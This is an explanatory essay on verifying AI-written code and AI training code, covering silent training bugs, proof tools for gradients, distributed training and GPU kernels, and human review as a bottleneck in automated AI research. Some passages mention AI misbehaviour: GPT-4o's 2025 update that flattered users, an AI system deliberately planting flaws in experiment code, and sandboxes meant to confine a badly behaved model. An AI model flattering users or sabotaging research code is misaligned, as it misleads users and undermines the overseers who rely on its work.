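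Others think the objection still has some force. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it. Keles points out that people trusted CompCert and seL4 partly because of social scrutiny. Experts reviewed the work, other researchers built on it, and the creators' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than this small community can examine. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions behind them.

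The 1979 paper was probably wrong about proofs. A computer can check millions of lines that no person would read, and several independent checkers can repeat the work. Constant changes to software are also less of an obstacle now that agents can repair proofs in hours. But the paper's argument about complex specifications has held up well, because no checker can determine whether a specification describes what people wanted.

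### Who checks a specification that AI wrote?

AI still writes specifications less reliably than code or proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 89.5% of its translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these faults. These academic results agree with those of Vempaty and colleagues.

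Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but no automatic method will be able to confirm that none remain. Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that people express what they want informally, while a specification is formal, so no algorithm can guarantee that the two match. Examples, tests and a second model can all find errors, but eventually somebody who knows what the program is for has to look at the specification.

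In mathematics, a successful proof can be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that they were correct was that the proof worked, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. A successful proof is weaker evidence that a software specification is correct, because leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier.

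Longer specifications take more work to check, and their length varies widely. On The Peterman Post, de Moura stated the main requirement for zlib in one sentence, while seL4's specification is 56% as long as its C code. Heiser's figures for two other verified systems, SeKVM and Ironclad, imply roughly 40% and 50%.

Suppose an engineer merges 800 lines of code a day, as in the earlier example, and each change comes with a complete specification, with the same ratio of specification to code as seL4. A colleague would have about 450 lines of specification to read. At 200 lines an hour, that would take two and a quarter hours, compared with four hours for the code. Proof would save less than half of the reading time, and formal specifications may well take longer to read per line. If the specification were one sentence or a short, obviously correct reference program, reading it would take minutes.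 But many programs can't be specified that briefly, and some goals, including many in machine learning, are hard to state precisely at any length.

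## Can the code that trains AI models be verified?

Researchers have proved that parts of the code that trains AI models are correct, mainly the parts that do well-defined mathematics, such as calculating gradients or splitting work across thousands of chips. Nobody has specified a good reward or a sound experiment as precisely. Many other training bugs are mistakes in handling data and saved models, which tests can catch if they compare the right things.

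Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the desired outputs.

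| Part of the code | What it does | What a specification could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU kernels | Run single calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) | The output matches the mathematical operation |
| Automatic differentiation | Works out gradients from the model's own code | The result is the true derivative of the loss |
| Distribution | Splits the model and data across many chips | The result is the same as on one chip |
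| Data handling | Turns text into training examples | Each example has the right format, and the loss covers the intended words |
| Reward calculation | Scores the model's attempts | The score follows a stated rule |
| Evaluation | Tests the trained model | The score counts right answers, on questions that were not in the training data |
| The experiment | Combines all of this to answer a research question | Usually nothing that everyone would agree on |

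GPU kernels are small programs, unrelated to the operating-system and proof-checker kernels described earlier. They and the items in the next two rows have mathematical definitions that don't depend on what anyone wants from the model. For rewards and evaluations, a specification can cover the calculation but not whether it measures the right thing. For example, someone could prove that a program gives a point exactly when a model's answer to a math problem matches the answer key, but the proof would not show that the key is right or that the model found the answer honestly.

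### Why training bugs are often silent

Nobody knows in advance what a model's weights should be, so nobody can tell that the finished weights are wrong by looking at them. Training also partly compensates for bugs, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss even if part of the program is faulty. The loss usually still falls, the run finishes normally, and the model is only somewhat worse than, or different from, what it should have been.

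*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the authors' work at Amazon. When one training framework loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 components. The matrices were square, so they kept the right shape and the program did not crash. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which would have immediately revealed the problem to anyone who knew the correct value. But the loss fell as training went on, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

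Other bugs affect the loss less visibly. In the training of another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the code that selects which words to learn from left out the marker that ends a reply. The model learned from everything else in each conversation as usual, but it was not learning when to stop.

### Errors that developers found late

The best-documented silent error in a large training run affected BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to a bug in gradient clipping, which limits how far one step can change the weights. The program split most of the model across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each. It applied clipping to those layers only on the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged.

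The loss and accuracy both looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating a different error. The repair took another 4 to 12 days; Jiang and colleagues give different figures in different places. Without that chance discovery, the developers might not have noticed the drift until they merged the copies at the end of training. In a small reproduction, merging the copies raised the loss on new text by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by about 3% after 4,000.

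BloombergGPT is a language model for finance. Its training code mistakenly applied weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights during training, to all of the model's parameters.

Software that runs a finished model can also have silent bugs. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed three that had made some of Claude's answers worse. The earliest began about a month before the company released a fix. In one of the three, a compiler error sometimes made the program discard the most likely next token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a company uses a model to generate training data or judge experiments, such bugs could introduce errors into its next model.

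### How common silent errors are

In a 2023 study, Chen, Liang and colleagues examined 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks and found that 24.3% produced wrong results without a crash. The sample contains only bugs that developers had fixed, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. About a third came from users' own code and another third from training frameworks. Mathematical operations and hardware accounted for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. The researchers deliberately chose well-documented cases, so these shares don't measure how often each source causes errors, but they do show that silent errors can start in any of these places.

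Hardware faults matter because proofs about software usually assume that the chips work. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs at ByteDance that passed general stress tests but gave wrong results on particular training data without reporting an error. ByteDance dealt with 40 such incidents by replaying the exact work that had gone wrong to find the faulty chips.

To catch silent errors sooner, Jiang's team built TrainCheck, which analyzes runs of healthy training programs and infers rules that should hold in every step. One rule is that copies of the same weight on different GPUs should stay identical. The team reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. Monitors that tracked overall signals such as loss and accuracy detected only 2.

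In the team's reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third. It can detect tiny differences between copies before they affect the loss. TrainCheck missed one error that ended training too early and another that corrupted a saved model, because neither changed the main calculation.

Plumbline, which Wen's team built, compares each part of a training run with a separate reference, such as the files that the model's developer released. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, 32 of them silent. Checks on individual parts, such as the data format or a single training step, were the first to find 29 of the 32. Checks on whole runs were the first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed those checks.

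Some of Plumbline's tests are simple. One fills every weight with the value "not a number" before loading a model, so that any weight the loader skips will stand out. Another trains a model for one step with the learning rate (the size of each change) set to zero, then exports it. Any difference between the exported weights and the originals reveals a fault in the conversion. An AI agent runs the tests, and a person approves its plans and confirms each problem, which requires much less human reading than line-by-line review. However, the researchers counted only the problems they found, so the share that Plumbline misses is unknown.

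Testing only the model would miss most of these faults. Of 18 silent errors that Jiang's team released, *torchtest2* (2026) classes 15 as undetectable by a tool that tests a model before training. Those 15 errors were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, the data loader or communication between GPUs.

### What it means for two training programs to be equivalent

A correct program that runs on one chip can serve as the specification for a program that runs on thousands. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, call the two equivalent if they give the same results for every possible input. A small matrix multiplication shows what this involves:

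```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |             | 43  50 |
```

To split the work, the program gives device 1 the first column of A and the first row of B, and gives device 2 the second column and second row. Each device multiplies its column by its row, and then the devices add their results:

```
device 1:  |  5   6 |     device 2:  | 14  16 |     sum:  | 19  22 |
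           | 15  18 |                | 28  32 |           | 43  50 |
```

The sum is right for any numbers, not just these. By definition, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product is

aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ

Device 1 calculates the first term, device 2 calculates the second, and the last step adds them. This argument proves equivalence for every pair of two-by-two matrices.

If a bug makes the program skip the addition, each device continues with its own partial result. That result has the right shape, so nothing crashes. If the program adds twice, the result is double what it should be, because both devices already hold the full sum after the first addition. Wen's team found this second mistake in code that split DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight ways, where it made some gradients eight times too large.

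### How rounding complicates the comparison

The proof above uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit format can't represent odd whole numbers just above 16,777,216, so adding 1 to that number gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose one entry of a larger matrix product is the sum of 16,777,216, 1, 1 and 1. A single device that adds them from left to right loses each 1 in turn:

((16,777,216 + 1) + 1) + 1 → 16,777,216

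If two devices each add two of the numbers and then combine their results, they get a different answer:

(16,777,216 + 1) + (1 + 1) → 16,777,218

The exact answer is 16,777,219, so the split version is slightly more accurate. Neither program has a bug, but a test requiring identical answers would fail.

Such differences can grow over a training run because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *AutoParallel* (2026) reports training a model with 8 billion weights twice, for 1,000 steps each time, splitting the work across chips in two different ways. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data, but their losses differed by an average of 0.82% over the last 100 steps. A bug with a smaller effect than that would be hard to notice by comparing loss curves. Even the reproduced BLOOM bug had raised the loss by only 1.1% after 2,000 steps.

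A team can detect smaller faults if it changes as little as possible between runs. In one of Wen's tests, repeated runs with exactly the same setup differed by at most 0.02%, but the difference reached 3.7% after a restart in which the program lost its count of completed steps. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from the *AutoParallel* experiment, which used different models and setups.

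Researchers can also compare values inside a single training step. *TTrace* (2025) describes doing this with a mathematical estimate of how much rounding error to allow. Wen's team instead measures the normal error and rejects a step if its error is more than four times as large. The error was at most 3.44 times the normal level in steps with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that failed because of a known defect. The limit separated the two groups only narrowly, so it could easily miss a milder defect.

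Rounding can cause bugs in training code. Training programs often save memory by storing weights in a 16-bit format called bf16. Around 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight increased by 0.000005 rounds back to its original value. In one of Wen's tests, with a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not reveal this problem, because exact arithmetic has no rounding.

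### Proofs about gradients

The first major proof about training code came from Certigrad, a small training system that Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote and verified in Lean. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ), which is common in machine learning. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). The attempt to prove this correct ends with the goal

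1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation is true only when x is 0, so the proof can't be completed. The right side is the correct derivative, so the programmer can also see from the failed proof how to fix the code.

Certigrad handles models that make random choices, so its gradients vary from one run to the next. The main theorem is that these gradients are unbiased, meaning their average over all the random choices equals the true gradient. This would be hard to establish by testing, because a small systematic error looks much like random variation. The proof exposed two mistakes in the faster version of the code, as well as assumptions missing from the specification. On a small image task, Certigrad took only 7% longer for each pass through the data than TensorFlow, a standard framework.

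The theorem holds for exact real numbers, though. To run the program, Selsam's team replaced them with rounded ones and used a matrix library that they had not verified. George, Cruden and colleagues' newer *TorchLean* (2026) proves that automatic differentiation gives the right gradient for any model built from supported operations, provided that the derivative of each operation is correct. But the proof does not cover the GPU kernels that make TorchLean fast.

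### Proofs about splitting the work

Lu's team built TrainVerify to check training distributed across many devices, at the scale of a leading model. The tool takes two plans for one complete training step, one for a single device and one for many, and replaces the numbers in both with algebraic symbols. An automatic solver then checks whether the results are always equal. If they are not, the solver produces an example where they differ.

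A direct comparison would be far too large, so TrainVerify divides the model into stages and checks them separately. If each stage gives equal outputs from equal inputs, the whole plan does too. TrainVerify also shrinks the matrices. Every entry in a large matrix product follows the same formula, so it can check a much smaller product that still includes the multiplications and at least one addition. Lu and his colleagues proved that, for the kinds of operations their theorem covers, equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size.

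TrainVerify used these methods to check a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs. The check took 8 hours on one 32-core machine, and checking a plan for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, took 9 hours. The tool also found all 14 real bugs that the researchers reproduced in a smaller model, each within a minute. These proofs need little human effort once the operations are formally defined. Writing the definitions for 40 operations took 32 hours.

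An eight-hour check is short compared with a training run of several weeks, but it would be a long delay for an experiment that takes an hour. Smaller models take less time to check, however, and a team can reuse a plan that it has already verified.

TrainVerify treats the single-device program as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that both versions share. It also assumes that the GPU kernels and communication software work correctly, and it ignores rounding. Some widely used frameworks, including Megatron-LM, don't produce the kind of plan it needs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes another approach, which repeatedly applies algebraic rules to both versions to see whether they reach the same form.

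### Proofs about GPU kernels

AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and several research groups have used AI to verify them. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), agents write a proof in Lean that a kernel gives the same result as a short description of the operation in PyTorch, the most common framework for AI research. People check the model of the GPU once, before the agents write any kernels, and can then rely on each proof without reading the kernel.

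One example is a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies matrices in blocks. Many threads load a block into shared memory, use it, and then load the next one. Between blocks, the code needs a barrier, an instruction that makes each thread wait for the others. Without it, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. A kernel without the barrier may still pass every test because the threads happen to run in a safe order on the test machine. Lean can't complete the proof without the barrier, and the failure shows which two threads conflict.

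The team also tried LARK on ten kernels picked at random from popular software for running AI models. LARK verified nine and found a bug of this kind in the tenth. This is encouraging, though ten kernels is a small sample.

LARK uses exact arithmetic and leaves rounding to tests. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead proves that two programs are equivalent for 32-bit numbers. It treats functions such as eˣ as unknown, because chips may round them differently. The proof therefore holds however eˣ behaves, as long as both programs use the same version of it. But it can't use rules such as eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, which rounding sometimes breaks.

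A proof in exact arithmetic can accept a faster kernel that adds numbers in a different order, but it does not cover numerical error. A proof that requires identical 32-bit results rejects many such kernels even when they are usable. *RESOLVE* (2026) combines proof with testing. Agents write a simpler version of the kernel, tests compare the two bit for bit, and a proof shows that the simpler version does the right algebra. The tests still cover only some inputs, but people no longer have to decide how much rounding error to allow in that comparison.

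### Correct code can train a badly behaved model

Even if a company verified all of its training code, the model might still deceive people or help with an attack. The proofs would show that the program had trained the model on the chosen data and rewards, not that those choices would lead to good behavior. A proof assistant can't use "be honest and helpful" as a specification, and people disagree about what the phrase means in difficult cases.

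A program could correctly calculate a reward based on users' ratings and still teach a model to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began to withdraw it within days. The company said one probable cause was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing tool Hypothesis, raises broader doubts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal tools to reason about usefully, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. He also objects to plans for proving that an AI is safe according to a formal model of the world, because someone would still have to show that the world model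 is accurate. For example, one proposal would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't understand human biology nearly well enough to write a formal specification of safe DNA.

These objections are strong against attempts to prove that a model will behave well, but weaker against proofs about training code, which is much smaller than the model it produces and often has a clear mathematical purpose. The objection about rounding applies only partly to TrainVerify and LARK. Their proofs miss numerical errors, but they can catch a missing addition or barrier, because that is a bug even in exact arithmetic.

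The main counterargument is that formal verification can still protect the infrastructure around a model. For example, AI agents often run code in a restricted environment called a sandbox, whose specification might require that nothing inside it can write to files outside. A proof that the sandbox meets this specification would hold whatever the model was trying to do, subject to the usual assumptions about hardware and configuration. The seL4 team used the same idea when it isolated a hostile Linux system on Boeing's helicopter. A company could similarly verify the software that controls access to its model weights. These protections would limit the damage a badly behaved model could do, but they would not improve its behavior.

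Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the safety problem verified software can solve.

### Is experiment code a matter of judgment?

Code for an experiment usually doesn't come with an automatic checker, as a programming contest problem does. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find out whether a new dataset trains a better model than the old one. The agent has to decide whether to use equal numbers of documents or equal amounts of text, what to do with duplicates, whether to adjust the learning rate separately for each dataset, and how many times to repeat each run. Any of these choices could change the result.

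People often discover such questions only while writing the code, so a more detailed request would not settle all of them. A proof could show that the program used equal amounts of text, but not that this was the fairest comparison. On this view, whether the code faithfully carries out the experiment is partly a matter of scientific judgment, and someone on the research team needs to understand the code well enough to make that judgment.

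The opposing view is that iteration exposes the errors that matter. Researchers build on one another's results, and an idea that worked only because of a bug will probably fail when someone uses it in a larger model. Boris Cherny's approach to automation, described earlier, also depends on feedback from results. Reading every line takes a lot of work, and skilled engineers can still miss a bug in code they use every day, as they did with the BLOOM error.

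However, iteration corrects some errors better than others. Researchers may look less hard for bugs when they get the result they hoped for than when they get a disappointing one. Suppose a company tests 200 ideas, of which 20 work, and silent bugs reverse the result of 5% of the experiments. Nineteen of the good ideas appear to work, but so do 9 of the 180 bad ones. About a third of the apparent successes are false, even though 95% of the experiments gave the right answer.

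The company could deal with most of these errors by repeating only the 28 apparent successes with separately written code. If the second version had the same error rate and its errors were independent, it would confirm fewer than one of the nine bad ideas. In practice it would probably confirm more, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. An AI system might also introduce a flaw deliberately, and a second version written by the same system could contain it too. Repeating a large training run also costs far more than repeating a small experiment.

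Iteration works best when mistakes are noticed quickly and do little harm in the meantime. An error in a small speed test may waste a few hours, but one in an evaluation that decides whether a model is safe to release may go unnoticed until people are already using the model.

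## When would checking set the speed of automated AI research?

Checking would set the speed of AI research if AI made almost everything else much faster but work still had to wait for checks. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck at the company, but its engineers now merge more code than they probably could if they still read all of it as they used to. Computing power for experiments may limit research more than checking does.

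### A simple model

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, including 20 for checking the code and results. AI then makes the other 80 hours of work eight times faster, so they take 10 hours. If checking still takes 20 hours, the project takes 30 hours in total, and research goes 3.3 times as fast.

More generally, let v be the share of the original time that went on checking, g the speedup of everything else and a the speedup of checking. Then

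overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − v)/g + v/a)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster. With v = 20%, it gives:

| Speedup of everything else (g) | Speedup of checking (a) | Hours needed | Overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 |
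| 8 | 4 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6.7 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5 |

These inputs are illustrative. The eight comes from the rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic, which probably overstates the real speedup, and the 20% is a guess.

At these values, the speed of checking matters most. Doubling it raises the overall speedup from 3.3 to 5, while doubling the speed of everything else raises it only to 4. Without faster checking, no improvement elsewhere can push the overall speedup above 5. The original share of checking also matters a lot: if it were 5% instead of 20%, the overall speedup in the first row would be 5.9, and if it were 40%, only 2.1.

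Checking can also take longer if using AI makes the code longer. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers produced about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to Kwa (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.6). If reading time grows in proportion to length, the 20 hours of checking become about 37, and the overall speedup falls to 2.1. The 1.8 may not apply to today's AI code, because the trial used much older models and this comparison covered only ten programmers.

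### Does the model fit Anthropic?

If checking takes 20% of people's time, it takes one day in a five-day week. At the same reading speed, checking five times as much code would fill the whole week, which is why the model has a ceiling of five. Output per person at Anthropic passed that ceiling early in 2026. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Checking eight times as many lines would take eight days a week, so people can't be checking this much code in the old way.

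Several explanations are possible. Checking may have taken less than an eighth of people's time to begin with, in which case the ceiling was above eight. The company's AI reviewer may have taken over much of the reading. Or a lot of the code may not be read closely by anyone. The public evidence doesn't show which of these is right, though they have very different implications for safety.

Kwa applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and discussion. Even if coding became instant, they would have time for only twice as much of the other work, so code output could at most double. Output actually rose eightfold, so Kwa concludes that the amount of other work per line is not fixed. Researchers use more code when it takes less effort to produce. For example,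 they may try five versions of an idea instead of thinking harder and trying one.

This is a good reason not to take the simple model too literally. But Kwa also points out that some of the extra code may be barely useful. For example, people at METR now generate tools they would never have written by hand, such as ones for displaying a project's tasks. Code like this adds to the line count without contributing much to the research or needing much checking.

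Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that human review had become "a new bottleneck" as it moved more code around the company. It also forecast that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't keep up with Claude. Only the first statement describes a delay that already exists, and Anthropic did not say how long changes wait for review or how much of the code people still read.

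Five months later, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is consistent with the June statement, since a bottleneck can slow work without stopping it from accelerating, and the company may have eased the bottleneck in the meantime. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at review specifically, or whether review stayed as careful as before.

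Elsewhere in the software industry, AI has not clearly made review faster. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review. Of all respondents, 29% said reviews took longer with AI and 24% reported saving time. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay on the programmer Addy Osmani's site, cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which programmers produced about four times as much code but delivered only about 12% more value. Some of that 12% may simply reflect stronger programmers using AI more. These figures describe ordinary software companies, whose tools and staff may differ a lot from those of AI companies.

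### If work does not wait

The model assumes that nobody uses code until someone has checked it. If a team instead merges code without waiting for checks and its reading capacity stays fixed, an eightfold rise in code cuts the share of lines it reads from 100% to 12.5%.

If the amount of code grows eightfold and reviewers can read no more than before, the number of escaped defects grows more than eightfold. Suppose 200 defects used to reach the reviewers, who caught half of them, so 100 escaped. At the same defect rate, eight times as much code contains 1,600 defects. The reviewers see 200 of these and catch 100, so 1,500 escape, 15 times as many as before. If they could pick out the eighth of the code that contained half of the defects, they would catch 400 and 1,200 would escape, 800 of them in code that nobody read.

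The team could also skim all of the code at eight times the usual speed, and review records would not show that it had been skimmed. A reviewer who used to read 200 lines an hour would have to read 1,600, more than three times the fastest rate SmartBear recommended.

Monperrus thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to review code as well as write it. In the model, this raises a along with g, so work no longer has to wait for review. The remaining problem is quality, because AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

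Some signs suggest that companies are accepting lower quality. Orosz (2026), who writes a newsletter about software engineering, noted that Uber measured how much more its heaviest AI users produced (52% more pull requests than lighter users) but said nothing about product quality. Orosz sees signs that quality is dropping across the industry, such as an annoying fault on Anthropic's website. A few visible faults are weak evidence about a whole company's code, but we would expect to see them if companies had stopped waiting for code to be checked.

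### Computing power for experiments

The simple model assumes that AI makes everything except checking eight times faster, which is too generous because experiments still take as long as the chips need to run them. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 hours went on waiting for experiments and 10 on deciding what to try, and that AI speeds up neither. The 50 hours of engineering shrink to about 6 and checking still takes 20, so the research takes about 56 hours and is only 1.8 times as fast. Making checking four times faster would then raise the speedup from 1.8 to 2.4, rather than from 3.3 to 6.7 as in the simple model.

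How tightly computing power limits research depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of it by working more or thinking harder. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. If it is above 1, extra labor can keep speeding up progress even when computing power stays the same. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power eventually limits how much labor can add.

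The result depended on what they counted. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, the companies used much more computing power per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labor can easily replace computing power. But leading models also grew, and a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero. In that case, a company that sped up its researchers without running more of these experiments would gain nothing.

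Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that fraction has changed much.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether small experiments predict results in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce runaway progress. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers are similarly split. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks there is a chance that limited computing power won't slow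 runaway progress until its late stages, while the research group Epoch AI argues that progress will stall if labor can't replace computing power.

A small experiment can be correct, and its code free of bugs, without showing whether the result holds for full-size models. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

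A middle position is that computing power and labor each matter about as much. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In the simple model, making checking four times faster doubles the speed of labor, from 3.3 to 6.7. Under this formula, research progress then rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which raises progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. So a year of new chips would help slightly more than making checking four times faster. Cotra's estimate, described earlier, rests on a similar formula.

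Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to argue that computing power has already mattered more than METR's estimate suggests. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. METR is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about computing power for research. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, so better data on how the company actually used its computing power could overturn it.

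### Choosing what to try

Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. In April 2026 the company said AI contributed mainly to engineering rather than research judgment, according to a passage that Kwa quotes.

Anthropic has since published a test of this kind of judgment. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

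These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So a model could help catch a researcher's mistakes but still make the research worse if it made every decision. It is also unclear how well Claude can judge Claude's work. Nobody seems to have used results like these to estimate how much judgment slows research overall.

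Anthropic argues that this limit may matter less than people expect, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. But judgment and checking overlap, because the company counts deciding which results to trust as research judgment, and tests and proofs handle that part of checking worst.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can currently do. Running more copies of an AI model speeds up the tasks it can already do, but a more capable model can also do some of the tasks that had required people. If the hardest kinds of checking still require people, adding AI reviewers of the same ability won't remove the delay caused by waiting for those checks.

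### Proofs and experiments need the same chips

Formal verification could greatly reduce the time people spend checking code, but finding proofs takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for running AI models and computing power for experiments among the possible limits on progress. Proof agents use computing power for running models, so a company with a fixed number of chips may have to run fewer experiments if it wants more proofs.

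The earlier rough estimate for proving that one small part of a library can't crash was $17,000 at public prices, almost as much as the $18,000 that Anthropic's agents used for their whole research project on supervising stronger models. At the estimated $37 per line for the cJSON library, proving an engineer's daily 800 lines would cost about $30,000. An AI company pays less than the public price to run its own models, and proofs will probably get cheaper, but the price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $300 a day.

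Checking a finished proof is a much smaller problem because it runs on ordinary processors. Some proofs also take few or no AI chips to find. TrainVerify, which checks how a training program splits its work across chips, ran on a single ordinary machine. Preventing even one faulty training run would save far more computing power than TrainVerify uses.

### Code that changes every hour

Agents can work on many proofs at once, so slow proofs don't necessarily limit how much code a company can verify. The bigger problem is that the code may change before a proof is finished.

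In the xv6 project, repairing the proofs after a change took several hours. Suppose each repair takes six hours and the code changes every hour. By the time a proof is ready, the code has changed six times. If the team then starts on the newest version, it can prove four of the day's 24 versions, and the latest proven version is between six and twelve hours old.

Proofs that take days would be acceptable for something like the sandbox that confines AI agents, because the company could keep running the last proven version while it worked on the next. They would be useless to a researcher who wants to try an idea the same day. Proofs this slow would suit only code that changes every few weeks, or changes that people are willing to save up and verify together.

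Dividing the program into parts helps here too. If someone rewrites a function without changing its specification, the agents need to prove only that function again. This suits a mature library, where people mostly make existing functions faster. In early research, the specification often changes along with the code, so someone has to write and read a new one each time.

Most experiment code is probably not worth proving correct. Suppose an experiment costs $2,000 and there is a 5% chance that a bug ruins it. A proof that prevented this would save $100 on average, so it would not be worth buying for $5,000. If the same code were in a shared library, where a bug would ruin 100 experiments before anyone noticed, the proof would save $10,000 on average and would be worth buying.

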